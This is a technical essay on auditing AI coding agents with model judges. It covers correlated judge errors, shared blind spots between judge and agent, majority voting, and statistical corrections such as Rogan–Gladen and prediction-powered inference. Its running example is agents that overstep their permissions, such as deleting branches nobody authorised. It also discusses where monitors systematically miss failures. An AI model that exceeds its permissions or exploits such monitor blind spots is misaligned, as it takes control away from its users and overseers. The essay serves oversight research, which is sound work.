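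For very rare failures, testing may never show whether two checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. An auditor should be equally wary of a claim that a catastrophic action would occur only once in ten million sessions if that figure comes from multiplying the miss rates of two checks. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which nobody could test at such a low rate.

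### Choosing a judge by its errors

Auditors would naturally choose the judge with the highest average accuracy. But suppose a second candidate catches 70% of bad sessions whether or not they come from the agent's blind spot, and clears 99% of good ones. It is worse on average than the judge in the running example, which catches 80%. The two judges would flag these numbers of sessions:

| | 1,000 bad sessions, 200 from the blind spot | 2,000 bad sessions, 1,500 from the blind spot |
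| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Judge that shares the blind spot | 1,790 | 1,755 |
| Judge that does not | 1,690 | 2,380 |

Only the second judge's count rises when the agent gets worse. An auditor checking whether the company's claim is false should probably choose the second judge, despite its lower average.

The auditor can look for shared blind spots without already knowing what they are. First, people collect sessions that they know are bad. The auditor then gives the target's underlying model the judge's instructions, has it classify those sessions, and tests candidate judges on the ones it wrongly clears. A judge that catches 75% of all the bad sessions but only 25% of those that model clears would be a poor choice.

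Some of the bad sessions must come from a source other than the judge's own flags. Bad sessions are rare, so the auditor will probably need to add known incidents or create test cases.

### Checks of another kind

A check that doesn't depend on interpreting the instruction is less likely to repeat the agent's misreading. For example, a script could compare every deletion in the code-hosting service's activity log with the branches that the user named. Suppose it catches 60% of the failures from the shared blind spot and clears 95% of good sessions. The likelihood ratio when it finds nothing is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42. If its misses are unrelated to the judge's, the auditor can multiply this by the judge's ratio of 0.81 to get 0.34, so clean results from both would cut the odds of such a failure by about two-thirds.

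If the auditor instead added a second language model that missed exactly the same sessions as the first, the ratio would stay at 0.81. The script would make errors too, raising 4,950 false alarms among the 99,000 good sessions and missing any action that the service doesn't log. But those errors come from what the log records, not from how a language model reads English.

Human reviewers may also misread an ambiguous instruction, and are more likely to if they have already seen the agent's explanation or the judge's verdict. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress the need to test whether methods for overseeing models resist this effect and work better than deferring to the model. An auditor can reduce the risk by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see anyone else's. For disputed permissions, asking the user who gave the instruction may be better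 still.

### Planting known failures

The auditor can also hide sessions with known failures among the real ones and see how many the judge flags. People could make these sessions by editing clean transcripts to include an unauthorised action, or by running the agent in a copy of the company's systems and keeping the sessions where it oversteps. The company shouldn't know which sessions are planted, and the auditor must remove them before counting the flags on real sessions.

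The auditor should plant several kinds of failure and report the results for each kind separately. If the judge catches 95 of 100 deletions that the user had plainly forbidden, but only 20 of 100 caused by misreading an instruction, the combined rate of 57.5% would hide how poorly it detects the second kind. With 100 cases, a result of 20% means the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to show a serious weakness. These results don't show how common each kind of failure is in real sessions, because the auditor chose the mix.

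A language model asked to write the planted failures will tend to produce ones that it can recognise as bad, and a judge with similar training will probably recognise them too. People should therefore write or check the planted failures, and some should come from real incidents.

Even tests based on real incidents can miss failures. Anthropic bases some of its test scenarios on past sessions in which Claude models behaved badly, and acknowledges that a new model would look safer than it is if it behaved equally badly in different situations. Invented scenarios can miss failures too. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version of Mythos Preview before using it widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. An auditor should therefore add new kinds of planted failure as new incidents are discovered, and rerun the judge on them even if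 it passed the previous set.

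## Does adding more judges make the evidence stronger?

An auditor who doubts one judge can run nine and go with the majority. This would work well if the judges made their mistakes independently. Suppose each judge catches 80% of the bad sessions in the running example and clears 99% of the good ones. The majority would then flag about 980 of the 1,000 bad sessions and almost no good ones, which gives an estimated rate of 0.98%, close to the true 1%.

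### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this idea in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters, provided that number is odd, and approaches 1.

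Judges that never see each other's verdicts can still break the independence assumption. Voters who read the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, even in a secret ballot, and model judges share the transcript, the instructions and perhaps much of their training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised theorem in which voters are independent only when these shared circumstances are held fixed, and some circumstances mislead most voters. Adding voters still helps on average, but the majority's accuracy levels off below 1. The limit is the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the correct answer, leaving aside cases in which they favour neither answer.

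In the blind spot example described earlier, one judge catches 95% of the 800 ordinary failures but only 20% of the other 200. A majority vote of nine such judges would catch practically all of the 800 ordinary failures but only about 4 of the other 200, because five judges would have to notice something that each usually misses. Adding eight judges would raise the total number of bad sessions caught from 800 to only about 804.

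If 2,000 sessions were bad the next quarter, 1,500 of them from the blind spot, a single judge would catch 775 of the bad sessions, while the panel of nine would catch only about 529. If false alarms were independent, the panel would also remove nearly all of them, so it would flag 0.53% of sessions when the true rate was 2%. The auditor would then accept a false claim because of the panel's result.

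### The effective number of judges

The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household may give similar answers.

Score each judge 1 if it is wrong on a case and 0 if it is right. Suppose every judge's score has variance v, and every pair of judges has error correlation φ. The sum of k scores then has a variance made up of k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of φv. Averaging divides this by k², which gives

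variance of the average = (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average of m independent judges would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0, nine judges count as nine, and with φ = 1 they count as one. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by k gives 1 / (φ + (1 − φ) / k). As k grows, (1 − φ) / k shrinks towards zero, so for any positive φ the effective number can't exceed 1/φ. If φ is 0.25, nine judges count as three, and a thousand count as just under four.

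In practice, φ is the average over all pairs of judges, and its value depends on which cases are included. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between two judges' errors is 0.56 on the bad sessions, so nine judges count as 1.6 independent judges. Over all 100,000 sessions, the correlation is 0.11 because independent false alarms on good sessions outweigh the shared misses, and the same nine judges count as almost five. An auditor worried about missed failures should calculate φ on sessions that people know to be bad.

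Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the formula also doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. In one experiment, they changed the correct answers so that a subgroup of judges was wrong together more often. The majority became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

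### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two possible explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

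| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Average error correlation (φ) | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of judges, out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The predictions come from a simulation that kept each judge's pattern of mistakes and allowed some items to be harder than others. On MNLI, the panel fell 22 percentage points short of the prediction and was only 0.2 points better than its best member. On the other two datasets, the best member clearly beat the panel.

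All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been right on almost all of them. The first five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent judges. Because the judges' errors were correlated (φ = 0.391), adding any number of similar judges could not raise this effective number above about 2.6. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94.

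Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways to combine the votes. One, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without using the correct answers. Another gives more weight to judges that were more accurate on labelled items. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction, including on a fourth dataset of paired chatbot answers. A third method, which weights the judges to offset the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on that dataset but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

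On SNLI, using only the best of the nine judges would have closed 46% of the gap, so Kohli slightly overstates the case in concluding that the judges are the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can overcome this. But the auditor would need human labels to find out which judge was best.

Human panels scored about twice as high as the models on the same measure. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the 100 available and estimated an effective number of 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the same pool of labels defined the correct answer, so if most people misread a sentence, their misreading counted as correct. It also treats the labellers as interchangeable and unconnected, while an audit firm's reviewers may share training and habits.

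### How far the result carries over

Kohli's judges compared two sentences, which is a different task from auditing. They didn't have to apply a written rule, search a long transcript or look for rare failures, so we can't use the 90.9% figure to estimate how often a unanimous panel would be right about coding sessions.

Some of the errors may also have been reasonable answers. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22, no label had the support of half the people, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer. But contested labels don't explain all the shared errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent judges.

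*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors where the experts were unanimous. It examined whether language models repeat the errors of a cheaper, faster type of model, and they repeated most of the sampled errors on nearly every dataset. On the medical dataset, physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 sampled items.

The estimate also depends on how the panel is scored. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three datasets and still got an effective number of about two when they scored each answer as right or wrong. When they compared the panel's split of votes with the split among 100 people, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly drawn human labels. This second measure doesn't penalise a panel for disagreeing where people disagree, but the result was still far below 32.

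Hossain and colleagues tested newer models on material closer to AI safety. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 compared pairs of responses from a safety dataset. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 68% of pairs, slightly below the judges' average individual accuracy of 71%. These were also short comparisons rather than agent transcripts, but the results give an auditor little reason to expect stronger models to solve the problem of correlated errors.

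### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for panels. It compared a panel of three small models from different companies with GPT-4, then a leading model, at judging whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The panel agreed better with human reviewers on all three datasets in the main comparison, with kappas of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 against GPT-4's 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. It also cost less than a seventh as much.

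This doesn't contradict Kohli's results. The best single member on each of the three datasets had a kappa of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.87 respectively, so voting added very little. GPT-4 was also sensitive to its instructions, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first dataset from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel's main advantage was consistency. The best member differed between datasets, but the panel was always close to it. The panel also varied less in how far it over- or underrated different models, which helps against self-preference. An auditor who has no labelled sessions, and so can't identify the best judge, might reasonably prefer a panel.

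Choosing members for their differences can also help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with models that ranked much lower. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the small gains in accuracy may be overstated. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five weaker open models to six leading ones. On that dataset, however, the mixed panel was right less often (91.5%) than the three leading models from different companies (93.3%).

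Some aggregation methods try to model the correlation between judges directly. *CARE* (2026) estimates hidden influences that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers, and separates them from answer quality. Kohli credits this approach with reducing aggregation error by up to 25%, but argues, without testing this, that it has the same limit as the other methods. Hossain and colleagues tested a rule that gives less weight to agreement among correlated judges. It did not consistently improve on a plain majority vote, and no reweighting can recover a failure that every judge missed.

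### Sending disagreements to people

A panel may be more useful for choosing which items people review than for deciding the verdict. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where any judge disagreed, so human review would be more useful there than on the unanimous items. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used disagreement this way to check existing labels. It pooled the cases where two models and the dataset's label did not all agree, and two people re-examined up to 100 of them.

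Reviewing only the claims on which judges disagree misses the mistakes they all make. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small models factual claims, some with a number changed to make them false. The majority accepted 42.7% of the false claims. Rechecking only the disputed claims against a trusted reference cut this to 20.1%, and all the false claims that remained had unanimous support. Rechecking every accepted claim instead removed them all and required about 8% more checking. This was a best case, since the reference directly contradicted the altered number. The nearest equivalent to that reference in an audit might be the user's account of what the agent was allowed to do.

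The voting rule also matters. Suppose the auditor runs three judges with the blind spot and has people read every session that at least one of them flags. If the judges err independently within each type of failure, people would read about 3,840 sessions, compared with 1,790 for one judge, and confirm about 900 bad ones instead of 800. A majority vote would have caught only 815. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies the same strict rule for database code, accepting a query only if every judge approves it. If instead all three judges missed the same 160 blind-spot sessions, people would confirm only 840 bad sessions, and every judge would have cleared the other 160.

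### What a unanimous panel shows

Multiplying miss rates is as unsafe for a panel of judges as for any two checks. If each of nine judges misses 20% of bad sessions, multiplying gives a chance of about one in two million that all nine miss a given bad session. But with the blind spot, all nine would clear about 27 of the 1,000 bad sessions even if their errors within it were independent, and 160 if they all missed the same ones. The auditor can't tell from the clearances which of these situations applies.

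Nine verdicts on each of 1,000 sessions do not amount to 9,000 observations. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote separately, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each case once.

Close agreement can also hide a bias that all the judges share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models scored diagnoses and agreed so closely that their median score offered no clear advantage over their mean. But they were also consistently stricter than medical experts, which the researchers could see only by comparing the models' scores with 300 expert scores. Unanimity may even be a warning sign. *Too good to be true* (2016) examines when increasingly consistent evidence stops adding confidence or reduces it. If nine judges all clear sessions on which careful human reviewers are split, a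 likely explanation is that the judges all read the rule the same way.

For the audit file, the panel is best treated as a single judge, whose combined verdicts the auditor tests like any other judge's. Besides the usual record of models and instructions, the file can state how the judges voted and how many known bad sessions they all cleared. Without known bad sessions, the file can still record that the judges agreed, but the auditor can't use that agreement to estimate how many bad sessions they all missed.

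## How can human review correct a judge's figures?

In the running example, the judge flags 1.79% of sessions although only 1% are bad, and collecting more verdicts would only make the wrong figure more precise. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical model that corrects for a judge's known biases. Fitted to verdicts on chatbot answers, the model estimated that GPT-4 favoured longer answers and models from its own provider. This method needs no new human labels, but it can only remove biases that somebody has thought to include, and an auditor usually can't list in advance the ways a judge might misread a coding session. The auditor can instead have people label some sessions and use those labels to estimate how far the judge's count is off.

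### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rearranging the first section's formula for the share of sessions flagged gives

share flagged = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

If people have measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity, prevalence is the only unknown. Solving for it gives

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, it gives (0.0179 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0079 / 0.79 = 1%. The numerator subtracts the 1% of sessions that the judge would flag even if the agent never overstepped. Dividing by 0.79 makes up for the bad sessions the judge misses.

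The correction also works for the earlier weak judge, which caught 22% of bad sessions and flagged 1.42% of all sessions. Subtracting its 1% false-positive rate from both figures leaves 0.21 and 0.0042, and 0.0042 / 0.21 gives the true rate of 2%.

### When the error rates are uncertain

An auditor can only estimate sensitivity and specificity, and small errors in specificity change the corrected rate a lot when failures are rare. If the auditor put specificity at 98.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be 0.37%. At 99.5% it would be 1.62%, and the auditor would wrongly reject the company's claim. Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. Putting it at 70% instead of 80% would give a corrected rate of 1.14%, and putting it at 90% would give 0.89%.

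Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that takes this uncertainty into account. Suppose people have labelled m₀ good sessions and m₁ bad ones. Because the judge has read every session the claim covers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[(1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + prevalence² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

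With 1,000 good sessions and 200 bad ones, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.8%, so the auditor couldn't accept or reject a ceiling of 1.5%. Nearly all of the width comes from uncertainty about specificity, so labelling more bad sessions would hardly narrow it. For a fixed number of labels, the interval is narrowest with about 25 good sessions for every bad one. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with perhaps ten cases of each kind, to find the best split.

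The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge. At 0, the judge flags good and bad sessions at the same rate, so its count contains no information about prevalence and the formula divides by zero. Just above 0, the formula magnifies every error in the measured rates. The weak judge has a J of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for the judge in the running example. With the same 1,200 labels, the weak judge's interval around the true rate of 2% would run from 0 to 4.9%.

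The formula can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find similar items in different reviews of the same scientific paper. The model's measured specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, so the formula gave a negative share whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. The study set the corrected share to zero in those cases.

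Setting negative results to zero is risky in an audit. Suppose people labelled only 100 good sessions and the judge flagged two of them. Its specificity would appear to be 98%, and the corrected rate would be −0.27%. An auditor who set this to zero would report no unauthorised actions in a quarter that had 1,000 bad sessions. A judge with a true specificity of 99% would flag two or more of 100 good sessions about one time in four.

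### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's count without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it under that name in 2023. Counting a bad session as 1 and a good one as 0, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Calculate the judge's average verdict over all sessions, which is the share it flags.
2. Draw a random sample of the same sessions and have people label them.
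3. For each sampled session, subtract the judge's verdict from the human label.
4. Add the average of these differences to the judge's average over all sessions.

A typical random sample of 2,000 sessions would contain 20 bad ones. The judge would miss four of them and raise about 20 false alarms. The difference is +1 for each miss, −1 for each false alarm and 0 everywhere else, so the average is (4 − 20) / 2,000, or −0.8%. Adding that to the judge's 1.79% gives 0.99%.

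The method works whatever the reason for the judge's mistakes. If the judge shares a blind spot with the agent, failures from that blind spot will appear in a random sample about as often as in all the sessions. But the estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the judge. In the running example, the judge makes 1,190 mistakes and the agent has only 1,000 bad sessions, so it is harder to estimate how far off the judge is than to estimate the share of bad sessions directly.

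A later version, called PPI++, solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all sessions − judge's average in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the running example is about 0.44. Suppose the sample happened to contain 26 bad sessions instead of 20, so the human labels alone gave an estimate of 1.3%. The judge might flag 2.05% of this sample, compared with 1.79% of all sessions. This suggests the sample has more than its share of bad sessions, so the weighted method lowers the estimate to 1.19%.

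The table below compares the methods on the same random sample of 2,000 sessions. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Approximate 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Human labels alone | 0.56% to 1.44% | 2,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.41% to 1.59% | 1,080 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 0.52% to 1.48% | 1,670 |
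| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 0.65% to 1.35% | 3,080 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction makes the 2,000 labels worth little more than half as much as they would be without the judge. (All four intervals are rough, because they depend on only about 20 bad sessions.)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the order of the last three rows holds generally for large random samples and imperfect judges that do better than chance. They also tested the methods on people's votes comparing Claude Opus 4's answers with those of three other models. They used a tenth of the votes, between 40 and 50 per pair of models, to correct the figures from two judges whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The Rogan–Gladen intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, which is nearly useless. The weighted method's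 intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. In some cases, intervals based on the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because the labelled cases don't have to contain the same share of failures as the audited ones. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labelled test sessions, half of them bad. The judge would miss 100 of the bad ones and flag five of the good ones, so plain prediction-powered inference would add 9.5 points and estimate a rate of 11.3%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 1%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same on the test sessions as on the real ones. An auditor who can draw a random sample of the company's sessions doesn't need that assumption and should use the weighted method.

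Both methods adjust the judge's figures towards what the reviewers would say, so they carry over the reviewers' mistakes. The reviewers described earlier, who catch 90% of bad sessions and clear 99.5% of good ones, would lead the auditor to estimate that about 1.4% of sessions are bad. Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first may also copy its errors, which makes the correction too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges this problem, since its labelling form displayed the verdict.

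### How much human work a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out the most that a judge can add to a random sample of human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, each label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the running example, ρ is about 0.59, so each label does the work of about 1.5. Weighted prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when the judge has scored far more sessions than people have labelled. Having the judge score another million sessions would not raise it. For the weak judge, ρ is about 0.25 and each label does the work of only 1.07.

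High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. The judge in the running example classifies 98.8% of sessions correctly but saves only about a third of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, there are cases in which the judge saves no labels.

Their main theorem covers judges that agree with the truth in at least half of all cases, but no more often than the target succeeds. For such a judge, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so using it can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The theorem assumes that verdicts and labels are yes or no, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses no other information about individual cases.

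The running example meets these conditions, since the judge assesses 98.8% of sessions correctly and the agent stays within its permissions in 99%. Any judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the agent has failures would meet them, so the limit is hard to escape when failures are rare. If an agent oversteps its permissions in one session in 1,000, a judge would have to be wrong in fewer than one session in 1,000 to escape the limit.

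A better judge can save more. If it makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the agent has failures, the limit rises from two to ten. This could happen where checking the work is much easier than doing it, for example if the judge can see a list of the branches the user allowed the agent to delete. The auditor can also have people label a larger share of the flagged sessions than of the others, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

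In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old, but their age doesn't affect the theorem, which depends on how the judge's mistakes compare with the target's failures.

### Error rates that don't carry over

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may want to measure a judge once and use its error rates for several agents. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether a case is good or bad. But suppose the auditor measures the judge on one company's agent and applies the error rates to a second agent, whose good sessions are slightly more confusing. The judge clears 98.5% of those instead of 99%. If 1% of the second agent's sessions are bad, the judge will flag 2.29% of them all, and the corrected estimate of the bad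 share will be 1.63%. The agent meets the 1.5% ceiling, but the half-point drop in specificity puts its estimate above that ceiling.

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that any method that shares error rates in this way divides the mismatch by J. Fiedler tested this by comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate on biology, but the uncorrected verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. Correcting both models with the same error rates made the error worse, increasing Qwen's supposed lead to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

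The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ranged from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. Weighted prediction-powered inference, also with separate labels, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. These checks can miss problems, as they did on maths questions, where they looked fairly good but the shared correction still put Qwen 9 points ahead when the two models were almost tied.

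Updates to a single agent cause the same problem. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 35 coding agents that had tried to fix the same 250 software issues. Automated tests had established whether each fix worked. Three judges saw only the issue and the proposed fix, and Li compared each judge's verdicts on 20 pairs of successive agent versions, for 60 comparisons in total. The uncorrected verdicts misstated the difference between two versions by 3.8 percentage points on average. When Li corrected the new version's score with error rates measured on the old one, the average error rose to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons became less accurate.

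Low values of J explain part of this, since they magnify ordinary sampling noise. Li therefore simulated judges whose mistakes did not depend on the agent. For these judges, the correction multiplied the error by an average of at most about 1.7, compared with 5.2 for the real judges.

The judges were also more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a stronger agent. They accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents at a rate 21 to 26 percentage points higher than those from the weaker half, after Li adjusted for which issues each agent had failed. An auditor who reused last year's error rates on an improved agent would therefore tend to overestimate how many of its failures the judge catches. The tests sometimes misclassify a fix, and Li had no independent human labels to check them against. A separate model disputed 23% of the sampled test failures that most judges had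 accepted, but it did not dispute them more often for stronger agents.

Li also compared two customer-service agents, one based on GPT-4o and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's official success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put it almost 18 points ahead. The company policy in the test told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude often broke this rule, and many of the judge's rejections cited it. The official score checked only the final state of the database, and the judge may have been right under the policy. Before correcting a judge's figures, an auditor has to make sure that the judge and the human reviewers are applying the same rule.

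A judge's error rates can change with the kind of case, even when the judge and target stay the same. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured judges' sensitivity and specificity on a full test set and used them to correct accuracy figures, including figures for easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected figures, 30 were above 100%. For 28 of those, the whole interval was above 100%, so a larger sample would not have solved the problem.

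Prediction-powered inference is also limited, because it needs human labels from the cases in question. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) included a separate audit of 288 cases but did not use it to correct results on 300 others, because it had no evidence that the errors would be the same in both sets.

### Assuming only limits on the judge's errors

An auditor who can't say exactly how often a judge errs may still be confident that its error rates lie within certain limits. Suppose the auditor assumes that the judge catches at least 70% of bad sessions and clears between 98.8% and 99.2% of good ones. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a true rate of bad sessions between 0.60% and 1.43%, so the company's claim holds anywhere within those limits. That conclusion would fail if the judge caught fewer than about 67% of bad sessions, so the auditor can concentrate on whether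 the judge could be that weak, for instance because it consistently misses one kind of bad session.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such limits into the estimate. Their method looks for the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that would make the observed verdicts and human labels most likely, but it restricts the last two to ranges derived from the human labels. If the judge caught 16 of the 20 bad sessions in a sample, the method would allow a sensitivity of roughly 67% to 87%. More labels would narrow the range.

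This stops a small sample from producing wildly implausible error rates. In tests, it reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treated all cases alike. A version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels.

In exchange, the method introduces some bias when the ranges are wrong. By default it uses 75% ranges, so the true value may well lie outside one. This trade-off may suit a developer who wants small errors on average over many tests. An auditor who must defend one conclusion should be more cautious, and at least report how the estimate changes with wider ranges.

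### When to measure again

The auditor should measure the judge's errors again whenever the judge, its instructions, the target or the kind of case changes. How much new human work this takes depends on what changed. If the company switches to a new judge or rewrites the instructions, the auditor can run the updated judge on the sessions people have already labelled and recalculate the correction without anyone reading them again. But if somebody used those labels to choose the new judge or improve the instructions, the judge's results on them will look better than they should, and the auditor needs fresh labels.

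An auditor needs new human labels when the agent has a new version or takes on a new kind of work. In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, 2% of the next quarter's sessions were bad, mostly because of the blind spot, and the judge flagged 1.755%. An auditor who reused the old sensitivity of 80% would correct this to 0.96% and accept a false claim. In a random sample of the new sessions, misses would outnumber false alarms, so prediction-powered inference would add about 0.245 points on average instead of subtracting 0.79, giving an estimate of 2%.

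Companies can't replace this check by regularly running the judge on a fixed set of old sessions with known verdicts. As Li points out, such a set can reveal that the judge has changed, but not that a new agent's behaviour is causing the judge to make new mistakes. A small sample of new sessions is a better check, although it may be too small to detect a change that matters.

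## How many cases must people review?

A human-reviewed sample can reveal a judge's mistakes only if it contains some. When 1% of sessions are bad, a random sample of 50 will contain no bad sessions about 60% of the time. Financial auditors have the same problem with invoices, and they have rules for choosing a sample and deciding what conclusions it supports.

### Rules for audit samples

The international rules are in International Standard on Auditing 530 (ISA 530). IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's edition, defines most of the terms an auditor needs:

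- The *population* is the whole set of items that the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. In the running example, it is all 100,000 sessions.
- The *tolerable rate* is the highest rate of deviations that the auditor can accept, here the company's ceiling of 1.5%.
- The *expected rate* is the rate the auditor thinks likely, based on earlier work or a small pilot.
- *Sampling risk* is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than the same procedure would if applied to the whole population.

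The closer the expected rate is to the tolerable rate, the more items the auditor has to read to tell them apart. Once a population is large, its size hardly affects how many items the auditor has to read, so a company with ten million sessions needs about the same sample size as one with 100,000.

Sampling risk can lead an auditor to accept a false claim or reject a true one. ISA 530 treats the first as the main concern, because the second usually just leads to extra work. A larger sample reduces both risks, but it doesn't help if reviewers fail to recognise unauthorised actions.

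A selected item counts as a deviation if the auditor can't test it, for example because the company has lost the transcript, and no other suitable procedure is available. Otherwise, a company could improve its result by losing its worst records.

Every item must also have a chance of selection. The US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, adds that an auditor looking for omitted items must sample from a source that includes them. A sample of logged sessions, for example, can't reveal sessions that were never logged.

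Auditors may also hand-pick items that look suspicious, but under the PCAOB's *AS 1105* this isn't sampling, and the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". For example, about 45% of the sessions flagged by the judge are bad, and projecting that rate to all 100,000 sessions would give almost 45,000 bad sessions instead of the actual 1,000.

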